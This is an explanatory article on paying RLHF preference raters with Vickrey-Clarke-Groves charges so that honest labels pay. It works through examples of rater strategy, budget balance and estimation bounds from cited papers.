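# Paying human raters with Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments for truthful preference labels in reward modelling, and where rater strategy breaks the assumptions

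## Preference labels, raters and what it means to have a stake

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A rater (also called a labeler, annotator or agent in papers) sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers fit a scoring model to many of these marks and train the language model to give answers that score well. The method assumes that raters mark the answer they think is better, but a rater who cares how the finished model behaves has a reason to misreport.

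People in auctions can also gain by misstating what an outcome is worth to them. One remedy is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment, which charges each participant for the loss their report causes everyone else. Under certain conditions, truthful reporting is then each participant's best strategy. Whether this works for raters depends on what they want and on what counts as an honest label.

### From labels to a trained model

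*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the usual process into four steps. Raters first rank answers. Developers then combine the rankings where several raters judged the same answers, fit a reward model that gives any answer a score, and fine-tune the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A preference label records only which of two answers a rater chose and which they rejected. Raters for Anthropic's early models gave more detail, marking an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the developers reduced these marks to a binary signal before fitting the reward model.

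The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such labels into scores. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose raters compare A and B a hundred times and choose A 73 times. The best-fitting score difference is ln(73/27), or almost exactly 1. Scores of 11 and 10 fit the labels as well as scores of 1 and 0, because only the difference matters. Developers rarely have a hundred labels on one pair, so they fit a neural network to all the labels at once, choosing its parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The network then scores answers that no rater saw, so a rater's labels affect the scores of answers outside the pairs she labelled.

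The last step changes the policy, that is, how likely the trained model is to give each answer. Developers look for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda \, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, π₀ is the starting model, and the second term is a penalty that grows as the new policy moves away from it. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a rough guide, and a policy free to chase high scores will find answers that score well and are bad. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the solution in closed form: the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/λ). If the starting model gives A and B with equal chance, a score difference of 1 and a λ of 0.5 raise A to 88 per cent. With a λ of 5 the same labels raise A only to 55 per cent.

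Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model. It makes the same logistic assumption and uses the same labels, so the raters' incentives are much the same.

### Three kinds of rater

According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the labels for the most popular models. A developer typically buys them through a vendor, agrees on long and detailed instructions, and receives the data in weekly batches. A small contract might run for six weeks and cost about $500,000. The workers are usually paid by the hour. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, the job board AITraining.jobs' own count, put the median advertised rate on 5 December 2026 at $50 an hour, with typical pay between $35 and $150. Those figures cover all AI training work, including coding and expert tasks, so pay for plain comparisons may well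 differ. Pay also depends heavily on the platform. For the typical kind of work that people living in the United States can take, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* put the top platform's advertised pay at 4.35 times the bottom one's.

A rater paid by the hour earns the same rate whatever effect her labels have on the model. How she responds to that rate depends on what else she wants.

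A rater who wants only her wage gains nothing from labelling truthfully or falsely if her answers don't affect her pay. She will probably follow the instructions, but only as long as that condition holds. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who lied about their demographics or experience in screening questions to get better-paid work.

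A rater who wants to save effort may click without reading. Working conditions encourage this. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union and advocacy report on data workers in the United States, lists time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics among the complaints. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 survey in the Global South which found that about 34 per cent of working time on platforms was unpaid. Careless labels add noise to the scores but don't push them in a direction the rater has chosen. If a fifth of the hundred labels in the example were coin flips, A would win about 68 times instead of 73, and the fitted difference would shrink from 1 to 0.77. Payments for effort address this problem, but they work on different principles from VCG.

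VCG payments are meant for raters with a stake, who stand to gain or lose something from the trained policy apart from their pay for labelling. Suppose one such rater supplies ten of the hundred labels. She thinks A and B are about equally good answers, so her honest labels would split five and five. But she wants the model to lean towards A for reasons of her own, so she marks A all ten times. The count for A rises from 73 to 78, the score difference rises from 1 to 1.27, and, with λ at 0.5, the policy's probability of choosing A rises from 88 to 93 per cent. In a large dataset her labels would shift the result less, but she would still have no reason not to exaggerate.

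It is hard to say how many paid raters have such a stake. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their own jobs to AI models, and these professionals clearly have an interest in how well the model learns. But a rater can do little with that interest if she cannot tell what her labels will change. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) follows a woman under the pseudonym Katya who lost her work to ChatGPT and then took jobs through Mercor, a company that sells training data. Her managers spoke only of "the client" and never told her whose model she was training. She wrote model answers and marked conversations rather than comparing pairs, but the same secrecy would limit what a rater comparing pairs could do with her stake.

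It is more plausible that raters have a stake when they are also users. Chatbot companies sometimes show a user two answers and record the choice, and Hao and Duan study navigation apps whose drivers give feedback on the model that will later provide their traffic information. These users know which system they are shaping and are affected by the result, though most are not paid for their feedback.

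### What an honest label would be

It is unclear what truthful labelling requires of a rater. Coyne separates three roles that a rater might have. In the extension role, she stands in for the developers and applies their judgement to cases they have no time for. In the evidence role, she helps them find out either a fact (is this dosage correct?) or what a community thinks (would people find this offensive?). In the authority role, her preference counts because she belongs to a representative group, a sort of "mini-legislature", whose choices the developers have agreed to respect.

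The roles call for different raters and different checks. OpenAI's researchers, building InstructGPT in 2022, wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they chose raters partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels, with 75 per cent as a soft threshold. Coyne classes this as extension. Anthropic's researchers in the same year mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, which Coyne reads as evidence. Coyne's example of authority is "jury learning", in which a developer openly decides which groups of people should determine the result, and in what proportions. Testing raters against the developers' own answers makes sense for extension but would defeat the purpose of authority.

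VCG payments require that a truthful label report the rater's own preference. The mechanism charges each rater for what her label makes the others lose, which it can calculate only if their labels express their own gains and losses. In the extension role, every rater instead estimates the same developer's wishes, so a rater who gets them wrong harms the developer, not the other raters. VCG payments do not help with factual questions either, because adding up how much people want a dosage to be correct does not make it correct. They suit the authority role best, but also suit evidence gathered by asking a sample of people for their own preferences to learn the community's. InstructGPT's developers would have had to ask raters a different question before they could use VCG payments.

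Even raters asked for their own preference may not have one to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters make up many labels on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A payment that removes the reason to misstate a preference cannot create a preference where a rater has none.

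Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose with some randomness, so *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) defines a truthful label as a random draw with the probability that the rater's real values imply. An honest rater who values answer A more than answer B by 1 should still choose B about 27 times in a hundred. If she always chooses A, she has exaggerated, even though each label names the answer she values more. This gives a rater with a stake much of her opportunity to act strategically. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that this opportunity can disappear, because in the limit where raters choose without randomness and can misreport only which answer they prefer, RLHF approaches a voting rule under which raters gain nothing by lying.

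### The terms of the theory

The guarantees for VCG payments use terms with exact meanings. Suppose one policy is worth $30 more to a rater than another. If the developers choose it and charge her $12, she is $18 better off. This calculation assumes quasi-linear utility, which means that a person's well-being equals the money value of the outcome plus or minus payments. It therefore assumes that $12 hurts a poor rater no more than a rich one. The first rater's values are private if the $30 does not depend on what other raters know. They are not private if she would value the policy differently after learning from another rater, a lawyer, that its legal advice is wrong.

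A payment scheme is truthful, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible, if honest reporting is at least as good for each rater as any other report, whatever the others do. In symbols, for every rater i and every set of reports by the others,

$$u_i(\text{honest}, \text{others}) \ge u_i(\text{any report}, \text{others})$$

This is a strong requirement, and it is convenient because a rater need not guess what anyone else will say. The scheme is individually rational if an honest rater does at least as well by taking part as by staying out. This condition matters when the payment is a charge, since people took up rating to earn money. The scheme is efficient if the chosen outcome has the highest total value over all raters. If one rater gains $30 from a policy and two others lose $10 each, the efficient choice is to adopt it, even though the majority loses.

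### A rater who gets exactly what she wants

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which, without a payment, a rater's label can differ from her true opinion. Each rater divides a probability of 1 between two answers according to how much she likes them, rather than just picking a winner. One rater's true opinion is (0.6, 0.4), slightly in favour of the first answer, while all the others hold (0.2, 0.8).

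The developers pool the opinions by taking the lowest figure that any rater gave each answer, then rescaling these figures to add up to 1. If everybody is honest, the lowest figures are 0.2 and 0.4, and the pooled opinion is (1/3, 2/3). If the dissenting rater reports (13/15, 2/15) instead, the lowest figure for the first answer is still 0.2, because the others gave it, but the lowest for the second drops to 2/15. The pooled opinion after rescaling is then (0.6, 0.4), which is her true opinion.

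She needs to know what the others will report to get exactly the weight she wants. The minimum rule also favours her unusually strongly, because her exaggeration works equally well against one other rater or a thousand. Under a plain average with 99 others, the first answer would get a weight of 0.204 if she were honest and only 0.208 if she exaggerated as much as possible. She still gains from exaggerating under the average, and under either rule the others end up worse off. With the minimum rule, the weight on the first answer is 0.13 above what they want when she is honest and 0.4 above it when she lies. Park and colleagues propose charging her for the harm.

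## How Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments make honest reports pay

Park and colleagues' proposed charge applies an idea economists developed between 1961 and 1973 for auctions, public goods and large companies. To use the charge, developers would need to know how much money each candidate policy is worth to each rater. They could estimate these values from preference labels, but it is simpler to begin with raters who state them directly.

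The developers then take two steps. They choose the policy with the highest reported total. Then they work out the highest total that the other raters could have had without her, subtract what those raters get from the chosen policy, and charge her the difference. Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback*, give a compact statement of the rule. Write b(π) for one rater's reported value for policy π, and O(π) for the sum of the other raters' reported values. The chosen policy π* and her charge p are

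$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,[\,b(\pi) + O(\pi)\,], \qquad p = \max_{\pi} O(\pi) - O(\pi^*)$$

The policy that maximises O alone is the leave-one-out optimum, which the developers would choose if they ignored her report.

Suppose raters A, B and C honestly report these values, in dollars, for policies X, Y and Z:

| Rater | X | Y | Z | Others' best total without her | Others' total at Y | Charge | Value of Y minus charge |
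|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0 | 11 (at Z) | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 5 | 10 (at X) | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 (at X or Y) | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 13 | 11 | | | 5 | 8 |

Y wins with a total value of $13. Without A, the developers would have chosen Z, which is worth $11 to B and C together. They get $9 from Y, so A pays the $2 difference. C's report breaks a tie between X and Y, but she pays nothing because A and B together get $10 from either one.

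A would much rather have X. If she reports that it is worth $14 to her, X wins by 14 to 13. But B and C then get nothing when they could have had $11, so she pays $11 for a policy worth $10 to her and loses $1 instead of gaining $2. If she exaggerates less and reports $12, Y still wins and she still pays $2. If she reports that Y is worth nothing to her to avoid the charge, Z wins, and she pays nothing and gets nothing.

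### The proof and its assumptions

The same reasoning works for any values. Let v(π) be the true value of policy π to one rater. The other raters may report anything, true or false.

1. If the developers choose π, her well-being is v(π) - p.
2. Putting in the formula for the charge turns this into v(π) + O(π) - M, where M is the others' best total without her.
3. M contains only other people's reports, so nothing she reports can change it. She therefore wants the developers to choose the policy with the highest v(π) + O(π).
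4. The developers choose the policy with the highest b(π) + O(π). If she reports b = v, they maximise exactly the sum that she wants them to maximise, and no other report can get her a better result.

*Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (Holmström, 1979) gives essentially this argument and credits it to a 1975 paper by Theodore Groves and Martin Loeb. The argument shows that honesty is a dominant strategy, because it doesn't depend on anyone else being honest. But the outcome is guaranteed to be efficient only if everyone reports truthfully, since otherwise the policy with the highest reported total may not have the highest real total.

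Line 1 assumes quasi-linear utility, meaning that a rater's well-being equals the value she places on the policy minus her charge. Without this assumption, the sum in line 2 would not describe what she wants.

Line 3 requires a charge that the rater can change only by changing which policy wins. This condition is easy to break by accident. For example, if she had to pay a surcharge of 10 per cent on her reported value for the winning policy, she could save money by reporting a lower value.

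Line 4 depends on private values. If B's knowledge would change what Y is worth to A, then A's honest report is only her best guess, and the developers may maximise a different sum from the one she would want if she knew everything. Line 4 also depends on the developers finding the maximum, which is easy with three listed policies and much harder when they train a neural network.

*Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, uses "private" in a different sense from the proof. It calls preferences about one's own outcomes private and preferences about what other people receive "nosy". A rater who doesn't want anyone to see bomb-building instructions has a nosy preference, but her values are still private in the sense the proof requires, as long as she knows how much the model's refusal is worth to her.

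The rule is also individually rational, meaning that an honest rater does at least as well by taking part as by staying out. Her utility is the total value with her report minus the best total without her, which for A is 13 - 11 = 2. This can be negative if she dislikes every policy on the list, but if she stayed out, she would still have to live with the leave-one-out optimum. By reporting honestly, she either gets that policy for free or pays for a change that is worth at least as much to her as it costs.

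### From Vickrey to Groves

The idea dates to 1961, when Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, considered a market with too few traders. He imagined a public agency that buys a commodity from all its suppliers and sells it to all its buyers. To set the right quantity, the agency needs to know suppliers' costs and what buyers would pay, but both sides have a reason to mislead it. Vickrey proposed paying a supplier, for each unit, the price that would have resulted if that supplier had stopped at that unit. A supplier who misreports costs then either changes nothing or sells a less profitable quantity.

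Vickrey also analysed sealed-bid auctions for a single object, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. This payment is the simplest case of the VCG charge. If three bidders value a painting at $100, $80 and $50, the winner's presence costs the others $80, because the second bidder would otherwise have won the painting.

Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, moved from goods that people buy separately to goods that they share, which is closer to the case of a single model. Each participant pays a fixed charge and a variable one. The fixed charge depends on the quantity society would have produced if she had revealed no demand, so she cannot alter it. The variable charge is for the change from that quantity to the one produced, at a price equal to the cost of supply minus what everyone else is willing to pay.

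In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) considered a conglomerate whose head depends on information from the managers of its subunits, and looked for pay rules that would make the managers report accurately and act as a team. The general form now named after Groves pays each participant the total value the others report, plus or minus any amount that her own report cannot change.

With nothing added or subtracted, the three raters would receive $9, $7 and $10. Counting what Y is worth to her, each would then have $13, so all three would want the developers to find the highest total. VCG subtracts from each rater's payment the best total the others could reach without her. For A this gives 9 - 11 = -2, a charge of $2. The subtraction doesn't change her incentive. With or without it, inflating X costs her $3, the same amount by which it lowers the real total, from $13 to $10.

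Clarke's version brings in $5, whereas paying each rater the sum of the others' values costs $26, twice what the policy is worth to all of them together. Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, put the cost for n people at n(n - 1) times their average value. Paying a thousand raters with the same average value as A, B and C would cost about $4.3 million, for a policy worth about $4,300 to them together.

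Green and Laffont proposed asking only a random sample. Treating the subsidies as a pure loss, they found that the best sample size grows no faster than the cube root of the population. In simulations where the planner began with no leaning for or against a project, the best sample was 238 people out of a million, and 1,300 out of a hundred million. They also favoured small samples because one report hardly ever changes a large group's decision, so a participant loses very little by being careless or dishonest, even though honesty is still the best strategy. The same is true under Clarke's charges, which is a reason to prefer a panel of a few hundred raters to one of many thousands.

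### A wage that does not depend on the report

Under Clarke's version, raters pay for their influence on the outcome, and at best they pay nothing. Those terms may suit taxpayers deciding whether to build a bridge, but nobody would take a job on them. *Uniqueness of the VCG Mechanism*, lecture notes from Brown University, gives two reasons for subtracting exactly the others' best total: participants should not lose by taking part, and they should not be paid just for taking part. A developer who hires raters has to give up the second aim and pay them for taking part.

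The simplest remedy is a flat wage. If each of the three raters gets $20 for the task, A takes home $18, B $17 and C $20, and the developers pay out $55 instead of $60. Groves's form allows this wage, so the proof still holds. The wage has to be large enough to cover the charges because, although an honest rater's influence is always worth at least what she pays for it, she receives that benefit as a model she likes better, not as money.

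A rater's wage may vary with hours, expertise or language, as long as the developers set it without looking at her report. The same condition applies to promises of future work. If a vendor stops hiring raters with unusual opinions, their expected earnings depend on what they report, even if the wage for each task is flat. B, who pays the highest charge, would then have a reason to report whatever she thought the vendor considered normal.

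### Why the charges cannot simply go back to the raters

Returning the $5 of charges to the three raters in equal shares of $1.67 would break line 3 of the proof and let A gain by lying. She could report X as worth $12 instead of $10. Y would still win, by 13 to 12, and her own charge would still be $2, but B's charge would rise to $5 and C's to $2. Total charges would grow to $9 and her share of the refund to $3, so she would gain $1.33.

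No refund rule removes the problem entirely, because a mechanism whose payments always add up to zero cannot always be both truthful and efficient. Green and Laffont (1979) state this general result in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* and credit it to Leonid Hurwicz, Mark Walker and their own earlier work. Some outside party therefore has to absorb the surplus or deficit. This is the government for a public project and would be the developers for a labelling job.

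This is less of a burden for label buyers than for most users of the mechanism, because they already pay for labels. Clarke's charges are never negative, so a task can cost them at most the total wage. They will probably have to offer higher wages to raters who expect to be charged, but some of that money comes back as charges. Vickrey's agency, by contrast, ran a deficit because it paid suppliers more than the market price and charged buyers less. Vickrey called this deficit the scheme's "basic drawback". Every cheaper variant he could find either required outside knowledge of the right price or gave traders a new reason to misreport.

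Raters face a different risk when the developers keep the surplus, because the developers could then raise more money by listing policies that they never expect to train. Suppose they add a fourth policy, W, worth nothing to A and $6 each to B and C. Y still wins, by $13 to $12, but B and C could now have had $12 without A, so her charge rises from $2 to $3. The developers could remove this incentive by fixing the list before they know anyone's values, or by giving the surplus to someone who has no say in the design.

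The developers can also safely return part of the money, as long as each rater's refund depends only on the other raters' reports. For example, they could calculate what the total charges would have been without A and refund her a third of that, then do the same for B and C. The refunds would be $0.33, $2 and $2, or $4.33 of the $5 collected. With other values, these refunds can exceed the charges, and the developers would have to make up the difference. Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2013) look for versions of Groves's payments that minimise what participants pay without requiring outside funding.

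Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, show that payments can balance exactly, adding up to zero, when at least three people choose the level of a shared good and each person's value is a quadratic function of that level, with only the ideal level differing between people. A labelling task would fit this case if the policies differed only in how cautious the model was, and each rater's loss grew with the square of the distance from her ideal setting. Laffont and Maskin conjectured that this was the only non-trivial case where exact balance is possible, and proved that it is impossible for two people under mild conditions.

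### Why there is no cheaper rule with the same guarantee

If people may hold any values at all, no payment outside Groves's family is both truthful and efficient, so developers cannot find a cheaper one there. Laffont and Green (1977) showed this in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*. Holmström extended the result to much narrower sets of values, provided the set is convex, which means that a weighted average of two possible lists of values is also a possible list. For example, the set is convex if each policy may be worth anything from $0 to $20 to a rater.

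The example shows why, if we leave X aside and keep the reports of B and C fixed. Together they get $9 from Y and $11 from Z, so Y is the efficient choice exactly when it is worth over $2 more to A than Z. If A had to pay only $1.50 extra for Y, and Y were worth $1.80 more to her, she would exaggerate its value to get it, and the developers would make the wrong choice. If she had to pay $2.50 extra, and Y were worth $2.20 more to her, she would understate its value to avoid the charge. Only a difference of exactly $2 removes both incentives to misreport. Since only the difference matters, the developers may raise or lower all of A's payments by any sum that doesn't depend on her report.

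Holmström called the result "a negative one", because ruling out some values in advance usually doesn't allow better payments. Developers can therefore change the wage, or a refund based on other people's reports, but not how much a rater pays for influencing the outcome.

The argument requires some possible values to be close to the $2 mark. If developers knew that Y was worth either nothing extra or $4 extra to A, any charge between $0 and $4 would keep her honest, and they could collect nearly twice the VCG charge. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) derives the payments that raise the most revenue when possible values have such gaps. Holmström's counterexample has no gap, but one person's value has a sharp kink at the chosen outcome. Even a tiny lie then makes that person lose a definite amount, so a small extra payment can depend on the report without encouraging lies.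 Neither exception is likely to help much with raters, whose values for a model probably vary by small degrees.

A more practical way to save money is to require only that honesty be best on average, given what each participant expects the others to report. Holmström points to work by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet that takes this approach. The weaker requirement resolves some of the difficulties with Groves's payments, but it makes a rater's best report depend on her beliefs about people she has probably never met.

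## Learning a rater's values from comparisons and paying on the estimates

Few real raters could state in dollars what each policy was worth to them, as raters A, B and C could, but most can say which of two answers they prefer. Landolt and colleagues therefore estimate people's values from their comparisons and calculate VCG payments from the estimates. They published the scheme in May 2026 at AISTATS, a machine-learning conference. It is designed for a planner who shares out a resource, such as cuts in electricity use, and not for a developer training a language model. The planner minimizes total cost, which is the same as maximizing total value because a cost is a negative value.

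With raters and policies in place of consumers and allocations, the basic version has four steps:

1. The developers choose K comparisons for each rater before they see any labels.
2. Each rater labels her K pairs.
3. The developers estimate each rater's values from her own labels alone.
4. They choose the policy with the highest estimated total value and charge each rater by the VCG formula, using the estimates in place of stated values.

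### Values as weights on known features

No rater can label enough pairs to give every possible policy its own separate value, so Landolt and colleagues assume that values are linear in known features. Suppose the developers describe each policy by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how cautious it is and one for how brief. A rater who puts a weight of $3 on caution and -$1 on brevity values a policy at (0.8, 0.5) at $1.90, and a policy at (0.2, 0.5) at $0.10. In general,

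$$v_i(\pi) = \langle \theta_i, \phi(\pi) \rangle$$

where φ(π) lists the d features of policy π, which the developers know, and θᵢ lists rater i's d weights, which they have to estimate. The theory also limits the length of θᵢ to B and the length of φ(π) to L, so no two policies can differ in value by more than 2BL.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rater in the example prefers the more cautious policy with a probability of 86 per cent, provided the developers know how noisy her choices are and can treat a fitted difference of 1 as a dollar. They look for the weights that make her labels most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, point out that this amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features. A common kind of reward model has the same form, with a linear layer on top of a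 language model's internal features, but it uses one set of weights for everybody. Landolt and colleagues fit a separate set for each rater. If they pooled the labels, a rater could change her own charge by shifting the estimate of what the others want.

Raters usually compare answers, not policies. Under the linear assumption, if a rater values a policy at the average value of its answers, the policy's features are the average of its answers' features. The weights that explain her choices between answers then also give her value for any policy.

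It is less clear that fixed features capture what raters care about. Park and colleagues tested this on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. In one version they froze the whole language model and trained only a final linear layer for each rater. In another they also trained the top 30 per cent of the model's layers, and these reward models predicted raters' choices better. Developers could use those better features, but Park and colleagues learned them from all the raters' labels together, so the raters' estimates would no longer be separate.

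### Choosing the comparisons

Two policies that differ slightly in caution reveal little about how much a rater cares about caution. Landolt and colleagues choose more informative pairs by D-optimal design, a statistical method for getting the most out of a fixed number of measurements. Let x be the difference between the features of the two options in a pair. The method picks the pairs that maximise the determinant of

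$$V = \sum_{k=1}^{K} x_k x_k^{\top}$$

A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) explain in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Suppose every available pair differs by one unit in either caution or brevity, but not both, and the developers can afford 100 comparisons. Using 90 on caution and 10 on brevity gives a determinant of 90 × 10 = 900, while using 50 on each gives 50 × 50 = 2,500, so they should split the comparisons evenly. An even split also minimises the uncertainty about whichever difference they know least well. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that maximising the determinant and minimising this worst-case uncertainty always lead to the same design. Their theorem matters here because a payment scheme needs a guarantee for every pair of policies, since nobody knows in advance which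 policy a dishonest rater might bring about.

The design needs at most d(d+1)/2 distinct pairs, which the developers can show repeatedly. With five features there are 15 pairs, so a rater who labels 1,000 comparisons might see each pair about 67 times. A simulated rater can make a fresh random choice each time, but a person would remember her earlier choice, so the repeats would add little information. The developers could avoid this by showing her different answers whose features differ by the same amounts.

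The method also treats all labels on a given feature difference as equally informative, although the developers learn very little from a label they could have predicted. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison between two equally good options carries about 2.4 times as much information as one between options that differ by $2, and about 38 times as much as one between options that differ by $5. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that designs which ignore this are not guaranteed to be optimal, and proposes using the current estimate to choose pairs. This would be risky when raters live with the options they compare, as they do in the repeated version of the scheme, because a rater could use her early labels to steer the developers towards options she likes.

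Other researchers have applied similar designs to ordinary RLHF, assuming honest labels. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, choose a whole dataset of comparisons this way, and Landolt and colleagues' errors shrink at a rate in line with theirs. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) instead picks pairs according to how well the trained policy will perform. That is sensible for a developer who only wants a good model, but VCG payments also depend on the leave-one-out optima, so the estimates have to be accurate for policies that nobody will train.

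### Why pay stays the same during labelling

A rater's choice between two options depends on everything she gets with them, including money. If policy A is worth $1 less to her than policy B but she would receive $2 more under A, she is $1 better off with A and chooses it 73 per cent of the time. Developers who read her labels as opinions about the policies would wrongly conclude that she values A more than B.

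Landolt and colleagues avoid this by paying the same amount for both options in a pair. In the one-shot version, they pay nothing at this stage, but a flat wage per comparison would work equally well. The developers could in principle offer different payments and subtract them afterwards, but the subtraction would be right only if they knew how strongly money affects the rater's choices.

Fixed pay also helps when labelling and use alternate over many rounds. If a rater's pay and next comparison are both fixed in advance, she can't gain anything during the labelling phase by lying. Her labels affect only the policies and charges that follow, where the VCG formula applies.

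### The guarantees for a single round

Landolt and colleagues' Theorem 1 requires more than d(d+1)/2 comparisons per rater. It then gives three guarantees, each with a probability of at least 1 - δ, where δ is a failure rate such as 5 per cent:

- **Truthfulness:** a rater can gain at most ε by giving any labels other than honest ones, whatever labels the others give.
- **Individual rationality:** an honest rater ends up at most ε worse off than if she had stayed out.
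- **Efficiency:** if all N raters are honest, the chosen policy's total value is at most Nε below the best possible total, with ε recalculated for a failure rate of δ/N.

The developers' estimate of the difference in value between any two policies is off by at most ε. This bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes about four times as many comparisons.

The proof of truthfulness extends the ordinary VCG argument by one step. Let v be a rater's true values, v̂ the estimate the developers would get from her honest labels, and Ô the total of the other raters' estimated values. Her honest labels lead to policy H, and some other set of labels leads to policy S.

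1. Her well-being under any policy π is v(π) + Ô(π), minus an amount that her labels can't change. Her gain from lying is therefore [v(S) + Ô(S)] - [v(H) + Ô(H)].
2. The developers chose H because it maximises v̂ + Ô, so v̂(S) + Ô(S) is no higher than v̂(H) + Ô(H).
3. Subtracting this second comparison from the first removes Ô and leaves

$$\text{gain} \le [v(S) - v(H)] - [\hat v(S) - \hat v(H)]$$

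The right-hand side is the error in the developers' estimate of how much more she values S than H, and this error is at most ε. Even if the estimates of the other raters' values are badly wrong or based on lies, she has no more to gain.

For example, policies X, Y and Z are really worth $10, $4 and $0 to rater A, and $0, $9 and $11 to raters B and C together. Suppose that by chance A's honest labels lead to an estimate of only $1.50 for Y's value to her. The estimated totals are then $10, $10.50 and $11, so Z wins and A gets nothing. If she had exaggerated her liking for Y, Y would have won, and she would have paid $2 for a policy worth $4 to her. Her gain of $2 is less than the estimation error of $2.50. In this case her lie would also have raised the real total value from $11 to $13 by correcting a mistake.

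A rater can't rely on this, because she doesn't know before labelling whether chance will make the estimate too high or too low, but she can reduce the role of chance. If her values imply a 73% chance of choosing one answer, she could choose it exactly 73 times in 100. This would count as misreporting, since honest labels are random draws, but it would give the developers a better estimate.

The second guarantee needs more care because comparisons show only differences in value, not whether a person is better off than with nothing. Landolt and colleagues assume an option that costs nobody anything. They also argue that the planner can always ignore a person who doesn't help reduce the total cost. That argument holds only if the planner calculates each person's payment against the best plan that leaves her out, but their printed formula uses the best plan for the others from all plans, including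 those that involve her.

Suppose two households have to cut their electricity use by a fixed amount between them. If they share the cut, it costs the first household $2 and the second $3. If the second makes the whole cut, it costs the second $10. Measured against that plan, the first household saves the second $7 by taking part, so it receives $7, which more than covers its $2 cost. But the printed formula measures against the plan that is best for the second household, in which the first makes the whole cut. The first household would then have to pay $3 on top of its $2 cost. The truthfulness proof holds with either benchmark, since neither depends on the household's own labels. Correcting the formula would not help when everyone shares one model, because a rater who stays out is still affected by the model.

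### How many comparisons a useful bound takes

The appendix gives an exact formula for ε:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\kappa\left[\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + d\,\ln\frac{4eBL(K-1)}{d}\right]} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{d}{K - d(d+1)/2}}$$

The first factor comes from the noise in the labels and the second from the choice of comparisons. The constant κ measures how uninformative the most predictable comparison is. It equals 2 + e^z + e^(-z), where z is the largest possible difference in value.

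In a fairly easy case with five features, B = L = 1 and a failure rate of 5 per cent, values can differ by at most 2 and κ is 9.52.

| Comparisons per rater | Bound on the gain from lying | Bound with the corrected factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 5,373 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 336,000 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The correction concerns a lemma that Landolt and colleagues take from *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025). The lemma's proof appears to drop a factor of one half from an integral, and restoring it multiplies the bound by √2. At 1,000 comparisons, the corrected bound is no better than 2, which the developers could guarantee without any labels by assuming that the rater is indifferent between all policies.

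The figure of 5,373 comes from Park and colleagues' Reddit data. They took the five raters with the most comparisons and cut each one's training labels to match the least busy of the five. Even some of the most active raters in a well-known dataset labelled only enough for a bound of 0.67, a third of the largest possible difference. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take a rater 5,600 hours at a minute per comparison, and would cost $280,000 at $50 an hour. With the corrected factor, she would need about 707,000 comparisons, which would take more than twice as long.

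The bound for total value is weaker still, because all the raters' errors add up. With ten raters and 1,000 comparisons each, the uncorrected formula allows a loss of 14.5 out of a possible 20.

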